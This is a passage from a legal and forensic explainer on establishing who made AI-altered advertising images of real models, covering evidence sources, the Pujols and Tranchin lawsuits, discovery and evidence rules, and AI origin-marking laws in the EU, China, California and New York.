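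The Chinese fashion blogger Zhou Baizi had a related problem in August 2026. 扬子晚报's *博主吐槽被商家AI“融脸”成内裤广告模特* (2026) reports that an online shop took photographs of her modelling clothes and replaced her skirts with the underwear it was selling. After she sent a lawyer's letter, the shop removed some pictures but only cropped the face out of others. Her team said the remaining pictures were hard to prove. The shop's customer service told the newspaper it didn't know about the matter.

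Zhang Yonghui, a lawyer the newspaper consulted, advised people in her position to have a notary record the page immediately and to request a forensic comparison of the two sets of pictures. The notary's record matters because the shop can change the page at any time. He added that once the face is gone, the complainant has to show that her body or pose is recognisable, and that only the shop has its sales and profit figures.

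#### Advertising libraries

Several large platforms publish a searchable library of the advertisements they carry. A typical entry shows the advertisement, the account that ran it and the dates it ran. The start date can rule out any photograph taken later as the source.

Ad libraries are most useful in the European Union. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to name in their libraries whoever an advertisement ran for and, if different, whoever paid. They must keep the entry for a year after the advertisement last ran. But if the platform removes the advertisement as illegal or against its rules, the library must drop the picture and both names. A successful report can therefore erase the public record of who paid, so a complainant should save the library entry before reporting the advertisement.

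The libraries also miss a lot. Shein's product page was a shop listing, so it would appear in a library only if someone had paid to promote it. The libraries omit undisclosed advertising because the platform treats it as ordinary posts. Indicator lists takedowns of accounts associated with undisclosed campaigns for apps, which had received 2 billion views. The platform's tools may also make versions of a declared advertisement that the library doesn't display. An empty search therefore doesn't prove that a brand never ran the picture.

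#### Who opened the account

Platforms ask for an identity document or a company registration before accepting some advertisements. This check can expose a fraudster who uses Gala's name, since they are unlikely to have Gala's registration papers. But a matching company name shows only that the account belongs to the company. An agency may run the account, and a hacker can use a verified account without passing any check.

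Intermediaries make it harder to tell from the account who is behind an ad. Free Press Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Host 7,600 Ads For China App That Deepfake Women's Faces* relays a Tech Transparency Project finding that thousands of ads for "nudify" apps reached Meta's platforms through a Chinese advertising partner. The platform may then have to ask the partner who its client was. Funding can also be indirect. *Temu spent up to $962 million on ads* (Edwards, 2026) reports research finding that the retailer Temu's advertising helped finance many fake creators on Meta's platforms. A complainant who finds that a supposed creator posted her face should therefore also ask who paid the creator.

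#### Reverse image search

In a reverse image search, the user submits a picture instead of words, and the search engine compares the picture's fingerprint with those of pictures on the web. This works well when the submitted picture keeps much of the source image.

In November 2026 an account on X posted pictures that appeared to show the singer Miley Cyrus several sizes larger than she had been a few days before. Dupré (2026), in *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots*, reports that a reverse image search traced them to a paparazzi photograph of the writer and actress Lena Dunham in Shutterstock's archive. Someone had replaced Dunham's face with Cyrus's.

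The search found the photograph that supplied the body but not the one that supplied the face. An examiner who suspects a face swap should therefore run separate searches with the whole picture, with the face covered, and with the face alone. Covering the face stops it from skewing the results towards other pictures of the same person. If the original belongs to a picture agency, the agency's licensing records may identify a customer, although many people copy such pictures without paying.

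A search engine may display the date it found a copy instead of the date the copy was published, so the complainant's own dated file is better evidence of which image came first. Finding no earlier copy is weak evidence that no source image existed, because the source may have been a private photograph, or the generator may have changed it too much for the search to recognise.

#### Records inside the companies

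The records for the rest of the image's path are private. In its contract, a vendor often promises that it has the rights to every picture and agrees to pay the brand's costs if it doesn't. The promise shows who carries the financial risk, but the vendor may have made it without checking anything. An invoice can be more revealing because it may describe the job, such as "Studio, one day, one model" or "40 AI model images", and that description should match the brand's account of the picture.

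The upload record connects these papers to the picture. If the hashes match, the vendor had the exact file that Shein received, but the edit history is still needed to show whether the vendor made the face or only passed it on. An examiner should also compare the received picture with the published one, in case a Shein employee changed the face after it arrived.

### What an AI label shows

Platforms use several kinds of information to decide whether to display an AI label. They may read marks in the uploaded file, such as Content Credentials or a watermark. They ask users to declare realistic AI content, and they know when their own tools generated or edited something. Some also run detectors or send reported posts to human reviewers. Some laws now require labels.

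Viewers can't tell from any of this who made the face. A label based on a mark in the file looks the same whether the brand, its agency or a vendor used the AI tool. The label may not even concern the face. In 2024 Meta renamed its "Made with AI" label "AI info" after photographers complained that it was appearing on real photographs with minor edits.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a platform labels 60% of advertisements with a generated face and 20% of advertisements with a photographed face, the latter because AI changed something else in the advertisement. A label then has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.20 = 3 in favour of a generated face, and a missing label has a ratio of 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5. Both are weak evidence, and they concern only whether AI made the face.

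A missing label is somewhat more informative when a brand blames the platform's own tool, because the platform can label that tool's output without having to detect it. If the platform's policy is to label every face the tool generates, an unlabelled advertisement is evidence against the brand's account. The examiner would need to confirm that the policy covered that tool on that date, and check that the label wasn't hidden in a menu.

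A platform can also add an AI label after a post is published. Indicator reports that TikTok labeled some deepfake videos only after Indicator's journalists had written about them. A screenshot without a label may therefore show a post that was labeled later.

A missing label also doesn't mean that someone at the platform looked at the picture and judged it genuine. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted an apparently AI-generated video of a Scottish councillor. She reported it, but Meta's systems didn't prioritise it for human review (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate*). In September 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, ordered Meta to remove the video and called its safeguards against deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate". The Board also made nine recommendations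 (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). The video was an ordinary post, and Meta may review paid advertisements differently, but Schuman also had to press Meta for weeks.

### Making an image and publishing it

If a vendor supplied the picture, Shein can truthfully say it didn't make it, but the picture still appeared on Shein's website and helped to sell a shirt there. Shein partly acknowledged this by promising to strengthen its monitoring. An archived page is enough to show that Shein displayed the picture, but only private records can show who made it.

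It is less clear whether True Classic published the image. The brand paid for the advertising and its name was on it, but it had not chosen that picture. Cano told Business Insider that the advertisement had upset customers and could damage relationships with retailers, so people evidently held the brand responsible. If an impostor made the Gala advertisement, Gala could truthfully deny both making and publishing it.

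A complainant can make evasion harder by asking the company separate questions. Did it, or anyone it paid, make or order the picture? Who uploaded it, and from which account? Did anyone at the company approve it? When did the company first learn of the resemblance, and how long did the picture stay up afterward? A company that answers only the first question hasn't denied publishing the picture. It also hasn't shown that it was unaware of the resemblance, which matters most if the picture stayed up after the complaint.

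## Pujols v. Rainbow, 2026: what a court can order disclosed and how it weighs it

A company can ignore a complainant's questions, but if she sues, a court can order it to answer them and hand over its files. In 2026 the New York model Francheska Pujols sued the discount clothing chain Rainbow Shops over advertisements that she says used AI to show her in poses she never struck. Rainbow says her contract allows this. It has asked the judge to dismiss the case. If the judge agrees, the case could end before Rainbow has to disclose anything.

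### The photographs and the advertisements

Pujols signed an agreement with Rainbow in September 2024 and posed in its clothes against a plain white background. PetaPixel's *Model Sues Fashion Brand After it AI-Generated Pictures of Her* shows one of the photographs next to an advertisement. She wears the same pale yellow dress in both, but in the advertisement she is sitting in an outdoor fruit market. She also objects to a picture of her with her legs spread over a barstool and another of her holding a cocktail with her head on another model's lap. According to Loeb & Loeb's *When Does an AI Alteration Become a New Depiction?*, Pujols alleges in her complaint that at least one image exposed undergarments she had never modelled.

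Pujols first sued on 22 May 2026 and withdrew the suit a week later, when her lawyer said the two sides were trying to settle privately. The Fashion Law's *Rainbow Says Existing Model Releases Already Cover AI-Generated Ads* (2026) describes a suit filed in June, so the talks probably failed and she filed again. Rainbow submitted its argument for dismissal on 8 July. Gibson's *AI Replicas Put Fashion Brands at Risk* (2026) reports that the case was still pending on 27 August.

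Reports differ on when the agreement ended. Inside Retail's *Will AI-generated models become the norm in retail?* gives the alleged date as 15 March 2025, while PetaPixel's account implies March 2026. If Rainbow's rights had expired before the advertisements ran, even using an unaltered photograph could have been unauthorised, and the argument about AI would matter much less. Rainbow could reply that the release has no end date even if the booking did. The advertisements' start dates also matter because New York normally allows only one year from first publication to sue under its privacy law.

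Rainbow's public answer was that "we used our images properly". That is a claim about permission, and it doesn't deny using AI.

### An edit or a new depiction

Huffer and Life8 both denied using the complainant's photographs. But Rainbow benefits if each advertisement is an altered version of a photograph Pujols posed for, because its defence depends on a release that covers pictures of her. Pujols benefits if very little of any photograph remains in the advertisements.

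The release lets Rainbow use Pujols's images "without restriction as to changes or transformations", according to passages that The Fashion Law quotes from Rainbow's motion. It also permits composites and waives any right she has to approve the finished advertising. Rainbow argues that the release doesn't restrict the technology it may use. Pujols replies that permission to modify existing photographs doesn't extend to creating new depictions of her.

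Rainbow's argument about technology is strong. If a retoucher could replace the white background by hand, it is hard to see why doing so with AI would breach the contract. But this reasoning can also help Pujols. Painting a new body under her face in Photoshop would raise the same question of how much of the original photograph must remain for the result to count as a changed version of it.

New York courts have enforced broad releases against models who didn't foresee how their pictures would be used. Associated Press' *New York Court Tosses $10M Lawsuit over Movie Photo* (2010) reports that Irina Krupnik lost a suit over the comedy *Couple's Retreat*, in which a character uses a bikini photograph of her as a sexual aid. She had signed a release when the picture was taken in 2001, and a stock agency later sold it to the film-makers. The decision supports Rainbow's argument that a release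 can permit an unexpected use. It is less helpful on new depictions, since the film used a photograph Krupnik had posed for.

The original photographs are therefore the key evidence. An examiner who had every frame from the shoots could lay each advertisement over the closest frame. If the dress, arms and face line up and only the background is new, Rainbow has a strong case that it edited a photograph. If only the face lines up, someone has given her a new body and pose. If not even the face matches any frame, the tool probably redrew her from one or more photographs, or from a model tuned on them, and it is hard to say which licensed picture Rainbow altered.

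A published product photograph is a poor substitute for the complete set of photographs from the shoot. The fruit market picture may look like a new pose only because Rainbow never published a frame in which Pujols was sitting down. Rainbow also can't prove that it made an edit with the release alone, which is good evidence of what the parties agreed and when, but not of what anyone did to a picture afterwards.

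On a motion to dismiss, a New York court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so the judge doesn't have to compare any pictures yet. The court dismisses a claim based on a document only if the document conclusively defeats it. Rainbow therefore has to show that the release covers even the most drastic changes Pujols describes, but it isn't admitting that it made those changes by arguing this. In New York state courts, such a motion also pauses disclosure automatically unless the judge orders otherwise, so Pujols may have to argue about how the images differ from her photographs without seeing Rainbow's files.

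### Retouching and replicas under the Fashion Workers Act

The New York Fashion Workers Act makes a similar distinction. It requires consent for AI-made representations that substantially replicate or replace a model's appearance or performance, but exempts routine edits, which include colour correction, "minor retouching, or other standard post-production modifications" (quoted in Benesch's *Seeing Double*, 2025). The consent must specify scope, purpose, duration and pay, according to Foley & Lardner. GALA's *The Future of Fashion* explains that the Act covers advertisers and other clients as well as model management companies.

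Correcting the yellow of the dress and removing a stray hair are routine edits. Seating Pujols on a barstool she never sat on probably makes a replica, because posing is the performance a brand pays a model for. A new background is harder to classify, though catalogue retouchers have swapped backgrounds for decades and the change doesn't alter her body. Slimming her waist is harder still. "Substantially" and "minor" are matters of degree, and a judge can't apply them without seeing the picture before and after the change.

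An AI editor may redraw a whole face slightly differently even when a retoucher asks it only to smooth a sleeve. The examiner should therefore compare the files as well as read the prompt, because the tool's name and the prompt aren't enough to establish what changed.

The Act may not decide Pujols's case. Loeb & Loeb's list of her claims doesn't include one under it. She signed the release in September 2024, and the governor signed the Act that December, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Couture Compliance?*. It took effect on 19 June 2025. A model could argue that the Act applies to any replica a brand makes after that date, whatever she signed earlier. The file dates would then matter a great deal, and the clauses Rainbow has quoted would be weak consent, since they permit changes in general and don't specify the purpose, duration or pay for a replica.

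A separate New York law, in force since 1 January 2025, voids some vague replica agreements. Foley & Lardner lists three conditions, all of which must be met: the replica replaces work the person would have done, the agreement doesn't describe the intended use reasonably specifically, and she had no lawyer or union to consult. Emails from the negotiation can therefore be evidence about whether a signed release is valid.

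### Tranchin v. EBY

Molly Tranchin, a Dallas influencer with 400,000 followers, sued the underwear brand EBY in federal court in San Francisco on 9 June 2026. EBY had paid her to promote its products since May 2024, according to *Dallas Influencer Sues Over Apparel Company’s Deepfake, Partially Nude Instagram Post* (Casady, 2026). Hoodline's *Dallas Influencer Says Lingerie Brand's AI Edit Left Her Exposed* (2026) reports her claim that she delivered a tasteful video in October 2025 and that EBY posted a version in which her breasts appear visible through a sheer bralette. She says the contract let her keep ownership of the video and allowed EBY one round of reasonable edits.

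Tranchin has to prove more than Pujols about how the picture was made. California's deepfake statute covers realistic digital depictions that present computer-generated nude body parts, or another person's, as the plaintiff's own. If the camera had recorded Tranchin's skin faintly through the fabric and an editor had only raised the brightness, EBY might still have broken the contract, but the body on the screen would be her own, and she would struggle to show that the picture met that definition.

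An examiner can test this by applying ordinary brightness and contrast changes to the video Tranchin delivered. If no setting brings out the detail in EBY's version, someone added it. The test should use the exact file EBY received, because the version on her phone may contain detail that compression removed before delivery. Tranchin is better placed for this test than Pujols because she made the original and presumably still has it.

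The table compares what some of the claims require.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show about the image | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New York privacy law (Pujols) | It recognisably depicts her and Rainbow used it in advertising without written consent | The advertisement and the release |
| False endorsement (Pujols) | It is likely to mislead consumers about her support for Rainbow | The advertisement and evidence of how consumers understood it |
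| California deepfake statute (Tranchin) | Digital alteration made it appear to show her nude body | The delivered video and EBY's version |
| Copyright (Tranchin) | It copies protected parts of a video she owns | Both videos and the contract |
| Breach of contract (Tranchin) | EBY's changes went beyond the edits she allowed | Drafts, approvals and emails |

A copyright claim needs evidence that the AI output resembles the original work, as well as evidence that the original was used. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that in July 2026 a New York federal judge dismissed an artist's claim that the publisher had used AI to make book covers from his work, because he had not shown substantial similarity. Another court let a claim proceed against Tesla and Elon Musk over an AI image allegedly made from pictures of the film *Blade Runner 2049*. Loeb & Loeb's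 *Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) notes some similarities between that image and a well-known publicity still. Tranchin should find similarity easier to show, since she describes an altered copy of her own video.

She also has an unusual problem showing who published the video. The Fashion Law's *What Happens When a Brand Uses AI to “Alter” Influencer Content?* (2026) explains that EBY could post through her Instagram account, so followers saw the video as if it came from her. The account name is therefore almost useless as evidence of who posted it, but Instagram's access records should show whether the post came from her login or EBY's.

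### How a claimant gets the records

The work starts before the lawsuit with a preservation letter, which identifies the advertisement and asks the company to keep the files and switch off automatic deletion. The letter should also mention the agency and any freelancers, because a supplier can delete its files even when the brand keeps its own in good faith.

In New York, a company has to preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Pujols sent Rainbow a cease-and-desist letter in March, according to PetaPixel, so Rainbow's duty probably began then at the latest. The withdrawal of her first suit would not have ended that duty while the dispute continued. A company outside the dispute, such as the maker of an image tool, usually has no such duty until it receives a subpoena or court order. New York courts can order disclosure before a lawsuit to preserve information or identify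 whom to sue, but the applicant has to show that she probably has a valid claim.

Once disclosure is open, each side can demand documents from the other. Rainbow could object that a request for "all AI records" is too broad, so Pujols would do better to list each disputed advertisement and ask for the photographs behind it, the process records an examiner would have wanted from Huffer, and the invoices. She can also put written questions to Rainbow. Hoodline's *NYC Model Says Discount Fashion Chain Faked Her With Sexy AI Ads* (2026) reports, at third hand, that she wants the court to make Rainbow identify the people and systems behind the images. Her lawyer could then question under oath the person who typed the prompts, which is useful when the files show what someone did but not why.

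In federal court, the parties must normally confer before requesting documents. Peter Kang, the judge reportedly assigned to Tranchin's case, had scheduled its first case management conference for 9 September. His *Standing Order for Discovery in Civil Cases* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) applies to all his civil cases, alongside the federal and local rules.

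#### Subpoenas to agencies and tool providers

Either side can subpoena a creative agency that isn't a party to the suit. The agency can object to the cost or ask the court to protect its trade secrets, but its promise of confidentiality to the brand doesn't by itself excuse it from complying.

Records are harder to get from tool providers. The federal Stored Communications Act bars many online services from giving a private litigant the contents of customers' communications, even under subpoena, though they may be able to provide account details and times of use. Courts have not fully settled how the statute applies to prompts and uploaded pictures. It is usually quicker to have the court order the account holder to download its own history or consent to the provider releasing it.

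Retention periods can be much shorter than a lawsuit. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it. In May 2025, in the copyright litigation that news publishers and authors brought against it, a federal magistrate judge in Manhattan ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. A model complaining about a few advertisements is unlikely to obtain such a broad order, but she can reasonably ask for one account's records over a few weeks.

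#### Foreign vendors

If the pictures came from a studio abroad, an American subpoena may have no force there. The court can still order Rainbow to produce any documents it has the right to obtain, so the vendor contract is worth requesting early. A clause entitling Rainbow to the working files would put them within its control even if they are stored abroad.

Without such a clause, the claimant may have to ask the American court to send a formal request to a foreign court under the Hague Evidence Convention. This can take months, and some countries restrict pretrial requests for documents. If she doesn't know the vendor's name, she can often sue an unnamed "John Doe" and substitute the real name later, if she finds it before the time limit expires.

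#### Inspection and confidentiality

If the claimant has good reason to doubt what the other side has produced, she can ask the court to let an expert inspect its computers or accounts. Courts are cautious about this because a marketing department's computers also hold unrelated business files. A workable order would let the expert copy the relevant folders, let the company's lawyers remove privileged material, and limit the search to the disputed campaign.

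The judge can also limit who sees the results. The expert and Pujols's lawyers might read Rainbow's prompts while Pujols herself sees only the findings. Huffer offered to let journalists read its report only on the company's terms, but in court a judge decides what is confidential, and a company can't withhold relevant files merely because they are embarrassing.

### What privilege protects

Privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get or give legal advice. A related rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit, though the other side can sometimes obtain that material if it has a substantial need and no reasonable substitute.

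Neither rule protects ordinary business files from disclosure. If a designer typed a prompt in January and emailed it to a lawyer in June, the email may be privileged, but the prompt in the designer's account is not. An investigator's report to the company's lawyers may also be privileged, but the other side can still obtain the photographs the investigator examined. A company that uses the report's conclusion in its defence risks losing protection for the rest of the report, because the claimant can't fairly challenge the conclusion without knowing how the investigator reached it.

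Companies usually have to list the documents they withhold. The list can be informative even without the documents. For example, it might show that a brand asked for legal advice about "AI model images" a month before the brand says it learned that AI was involved.

### When the records are gone

Lost records have different consequences in the two courts. In New York state court, Pujols would have to show that Rainbow controlled the records, had a duty to keep them, and destroyed them with a "culpable state of mind", which can include ordinary negligence. The court presumes that the records were relevant if Rainbow destroyed them deliberately or through gross negligence, but Pujols has to show their relevance if the negligence was ordinary. If these requirements are met, the judge can let the jury infer that the records would have hurt Rainbow's case.

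Federal Rule 37(e), which governs lost electronic records in Tranchin's case, is stricter about adverse inferences. It applies only if a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the records and they can't be restored or replaced. The court can then order measures to repair the harm, but it can tell jurors to assume the lost records were unfavorable to that party only if the party intended to deprive the other side of them. Careless deletion might therefore support an adverse inference against Rainbow, but it would not support one against EBY.

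Probability supports the distinction between deliberate and routine deletion. Suppose 30% of companies whose drafts would prove the complaint delete them after receiving it, and 5% of other companies do the same by accident (both figures are invented). The deletion then has a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises a 50% chance that the complaint is true to about 86%. But if the tool provider erases every customer's logs after 30 days, the loss is equally likely whether or not the complaint is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 50%.

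Even a strong inference from a missing record has to be limited to what that record could have shown. If Rainbow deleted its prompts but kept every photograph and finished advertisement, comparing the photographs with the advertisements could still show whether the pose was new. The missing prompts might show that someone had asked for a provocative pose, which bears more on intent.

Missing records can hurt the brand as well. Law360's *Image Search Technology Raises New Copyright Questions* points out that image searches can now uncover pictures published a decade ago, for which a defendant may no longer have the papers that prove it had permission. A company that deletes its signed releases on schedule may lose its best defence even if it has done nothing wrong.

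### Who has to prove what

In most civil claims, the plaintiff has to show that her account is more likely true than not. That standard applies to the evidence as a whole, so a resemblance, an invoice and an evasive answer can together be enough even if none would be alone. Pujols has to prove that the advertisements show her and that Rainbow used them. A defendant who relies on a release has the initial burden of showing that it covers the claim. Neither side has to prove which AI tool made the pictures unless the tool affects one of those points.

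The party offering a picture must also authenticate it before the jury can consider it. Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the picture is what the party claims it is. This is a low bar, and the jury can still decide later that the picture is false.

A wholly synthetic image can be authentic evidence under this rule. If Tranchin offers a screenshot as a copy of what appeared on Instagram, someone who saw the post can say that it matches. To offer the same picture as an unaltered frame from her video, EBY would need the original file or a witness who knew how the frame was made. So the lawyers should state exactly what each image is supposed to be.

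Rule 901 lets a party authenticate evidence in several ways, including testimony from a witness with knowledge, an expert comparison, distinctive details, and evidence that a system produces accurate results. Under Rule 902, a qualified person can certify a system's records or confirm by hash that a copy is identical to the original, so a provider's engineer often doesn't have to testify in court.

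Pujols sued in state court, so New York's law on authentication applies rather than the federal rules. Under that law, if Rainbow created a file and produced it in response to her demand, the court presumes that the file is authentic when she offers it as evidence, which would help her considerably. The presumption doesn't cover files that an outside agency created.

### Expert methods and the proposed rules

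Federal Rule 702 requires the party offering an expert to show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably. Judges often consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, what its known error rate is, and how widely specialists accept it. For new scientific methods, New York state courts use the older *Frye* test, which requires general acceptance in the relevant field.

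A detector could fail either test because its error rate varies so much from one collection of pictures to another. An expert's subtraction of one file from another, which shows the jury where the two differ, is much less likely to fail because the other side's expert can repeat it in minutes.

Proposed Rule 707 is one of two proposals that would change the federal rules. It would apply Rule 702's reliability standard to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human witness would have to meet that standard. A brand could not simply submit a detector's "98% real" printout and leave the jury to interpret it. The judiciary's advisory committee on evidence published the proposal in August 2025, and the comment period closed in February 2026. Under the normal procedure, the rule can't take effect before December 2027, even if every remaining body approves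 it.

The committee also drafted a rule on suspected deepfakes, Rule 901(c), but held it in reserve in 2025 because courts had seen few such disputes and the existing rules seemed adequate. Under that draft, the party alleging fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that AI had fabricated the item. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 sets now. Neither proposal is in force in December 2026.

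The draft rule would matter most for the supporting evidence in a dispute over a face. A court can already admit an advertisement that both sides agree AI altered. But if a brand produced a photograph of another model as the supposed source of the face, and the complainant's expert found signs that AI had made that photograph too, the brand would have to prove to the judge that the photograph was real before the jury saw it.

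## The EU, China, New York and California: origin marks and disclosure required by law

A court can order a company to hand over only evidence that exists. Four sets of laws now require companies to create some evidence when they build an AI tool or publish a picture. Legislators wrote these laws mainly to keep viewers from being deceived, and none of them gives a person who recognises her own face in a picture the right to see how it was made.

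| Law | Who has to act | Evidence of origin that results | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of AI tools | A machine-readable mark that AI generated or manipulated the picture | 2 August 2026 for new tools, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Companies and professionals who make a deepfake | A disclosure that viewers can see | 2 August 2026 |
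| China's labelling Measures | AI services, people who publish, platforms | A visible label, and metadata with the provider and a content number | 1 September 2025 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers of AI tools | A hidden record of the provider, system, time and an identifier | 2 August 2026, amended 30 September 2026 |
| The same Act | Large platforms | Access to any such record in a post | 1 January 2027 |
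| The same Act | Camera makers | A hidden record of the device | 2028 |
| New York General Business Law § 396-b | Advertisers | A disclosure that the advertisement contains a synthetic performer | 9 June 2026 |

### The EU: one duty for tools, another for deepfakes

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, a company that provides an image generator must mark its output so that software can recognise it as artificially generated or manipulated. The Article doesn't require the mark to name the tool, give a date or distinguish a generated picture from an edited one. A provider could therefore comply with a mark that proves about as much in a dispute as a SynthID result, which shows only that a certain kind of tool processed the picture.

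The provider doesn't have to mark the output if the tool only assists with standard editing, or if it doesn't substantially change the user's picture or its meaning. Colour correction clearly qualifies. Lightening a model's eyes, as Elii Emeghebo says Peter Jackson did, is harder to classify because it changes few pixels but alters how the model looks. The European Commission adopted guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026, and Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* warns that the guidelines may narrow an exception that seems to apply from the Act's text alone.

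Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake has a separate duty to disclose it. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The editing exception doesn't apply to this duty, so a retouched photograph could need a disclosure even if the law doesn't require a hidden mark. The disclosure can be less obtrusive for an evidently creative work, and some advertisers will probably argue that their campaigns qualify.

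The definition of a deepfake includes objects and places, so an advertiser that labels an image as a deepfake isn't admitting that the face belongs to a real person. But the label gives the complainant good reason to ask which existing person or thing the advertiser thought the picture resembled.

Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed the EU's rules on high-risk AI systems but did not change the substance of the transparency duties. Many companies had expected those duties to be delayed too. Generators already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, and nobody has to mark content that was in circulation before August. The Act therefore does not make a missing mark on pictures from 2025, such as the J.Crew images, any stronger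 as evidence.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code on 10 June with practical steps for providers and those who publish such content. Under the first draft, from December 2025, providers were to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, since neither is reliable alone. In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance. If a provider has signed the code and a brand says that provider's tool made the picture, an examiner also knows which marks the original file should contain.

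### China: a number from the tool and another from the platform

China requires more detail. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require an AI service to write the provider's name or code, a content number and the type of content into each file's metadata. Services that generate or swap faces must also put a visible label on the picture, including on downloaded copies. The accompanying national standard requires the label's lettering to be at least 5% as high as the length of the picture's shorter side, or 54 pixels when that side is 1,080 pixels long.

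The content number can be more useful to a complainant than the label, because a provider that has kept its logs may be able to match the number to an account and a time, and perhaps to the uploaded source image.

People who publish AI content in China must declare it and use the platform's labelling function, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). The platform must also check the file and label it as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, or as suspected AI-generated if the platform has only detected traces of AI. Viewers can tell from the label what it is based on, which they usually can't do on Western platforms. The platform also adds its name or code and a content number to the metadata, so a saved copy may show where it was posted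 as well as which tool made it.

A user may ask an AI service for a copy without the visible label. The service can agree if its terms make the user responsible for labelling, but it must then record who received the copy and keep that record for at least six months. This is the only duty in the four sets of rules to keep a record of the person behind a picture, and it covers people of particular interest to an examiner because they asked for AI pictures without a visible label. A model who first sees the advertisement in its fifth month may have only a few weeks to get a court or regulator to act before the service deletes the record.

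This metadata is as easy to delete as any other. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* notes that the Measures ban maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the labels, as well as supplying tools for doing so. The ban gives an honest company a reason to leave the metadata in place, so a stripped file is somewhat more suspicious in China than elsewhere. Missing metadata is still weak evidence, because someone can lose it by taking a screenshot, without any malicious intent.

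The metadata duty also applies only to services. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers AI generation to the public, including through programmable interfaces, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. An agency that runs a model on its own computer for its own campaigns probably falls outside this definition.

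### California: which tool, when, and whether it created or altered the picture

The California AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and an amending law, SB 1000, changed it on 30 September. CalMatters (2026) publishes the amended text. Any company that produces a generative AI system accessible to the public in California must, as far as technically feasible, put a hidden disclosure in the pictures the system makes. The disclosure has to convey:

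- the name of the provider
- the name and version of the system
- the time and date
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created or altered the picture.

A mark that meets this standard would give an examiner much of the information they need about the tool. The recorded time could disprove a brand's account of when an agency did the work, and the tool's version would help the examiner rerun the prompt.

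The choice between "created" and "altered" is the closest the disclosure comes to identifying the inputs. An advertisement marked "altered" started from an existing picture, so a brand could hardly claim that it came from text alone. The label "created" is less informative, as it is in Content Credentials, because a tool can create a new picture from an uploaded portrait. The Act doesn't require the disclosure to list source images.

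In California, the provider needn't mark a picture if its system made only minor modifications, such as cropping, resizing, sharpening or changing brightness, contrast or colour. This list is much more precise than the EU's exception. It omits skin smoothing and new backgrounds, so a picture should carry the mark if an AI tool made either change. However, a provider might argue that lightening a model's skin is only a change of colour.

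Each provider must also offer a free tool that reads its marks from an uploaded file or a web address. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, says such tools will let consumers determine where content came from and, "in many cases, who created it". That is too optimistic if "who" means a person. The tool may not reveal personal information without that person's express consent, so it will normally identify the software and not the designer. The identifier is a more promising way to find the designer, because a lawyer can quote it in a subpoena to the provider. But the Act doesn't require the provider to keep a log that connects the identifier to an account.

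In the same press release, the chairs of the group that wrote the EU code's marking rules say those rules are aligned with California's. A large provider will probably build one mark for both markets. A complainant in Berlin may therefore find the California details in a file even though EU law doesn't require them.

When the Act took effect in August, it also required providers to offer users the option of a visible label. SB 1000 dropped that requirement (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). Becker's reason was that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic, even when it is not (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2026). Brands already encourage this mistake when they cite a missing mark as proof of authenticity.

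#### Platforms and cameras

From 1 January 2027, social media, file-sharing and messaging platforms and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users must check posts for this kind of data and let users inspect it. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) also forbids them from knowingly stripping the data from content that people upload or download, as far as technically feasible. If platforms comply, the copy that a complainant saves from her feed should still contain the data, which most platforms now delete.

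The duty covers only data compatible with widely adopted standards. Content Credentials should qualify, but a company's private watermark may not. The duty also does not cover an ordinary online shop, so it would not have applied to Shein's product page.

Cameras and phones follow in 2028, when manufacturers must start building in a record of the device. This should eventually help brands that did photograph a real person, though most of today's professional cameras will stay in use for years.

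### New York: a label that denies a likeness

Since 9 June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose conspicuously that an advertisement contains a synthetic performer, but it does not require a hidden mark. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a synthetic performer as a digital figure intended to look like a human performer "who is not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". The law therefore covers invented people and excludes recognisable replicas of real performers.

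A brand that labels a figure as a synthetic performer is treating it as no particular person. Reed Smith's *Fake Performer, Real Penalty* describes the required message as telling viewers that "the person isn't real". A model who says that the figure is her is therefore also saying that the brand used the wrong label. The disclosure law does not affect claims under New York's privacy law, which requires a model's written consent for a recognisable replica and is the basis of Francheska Pujols's suit.

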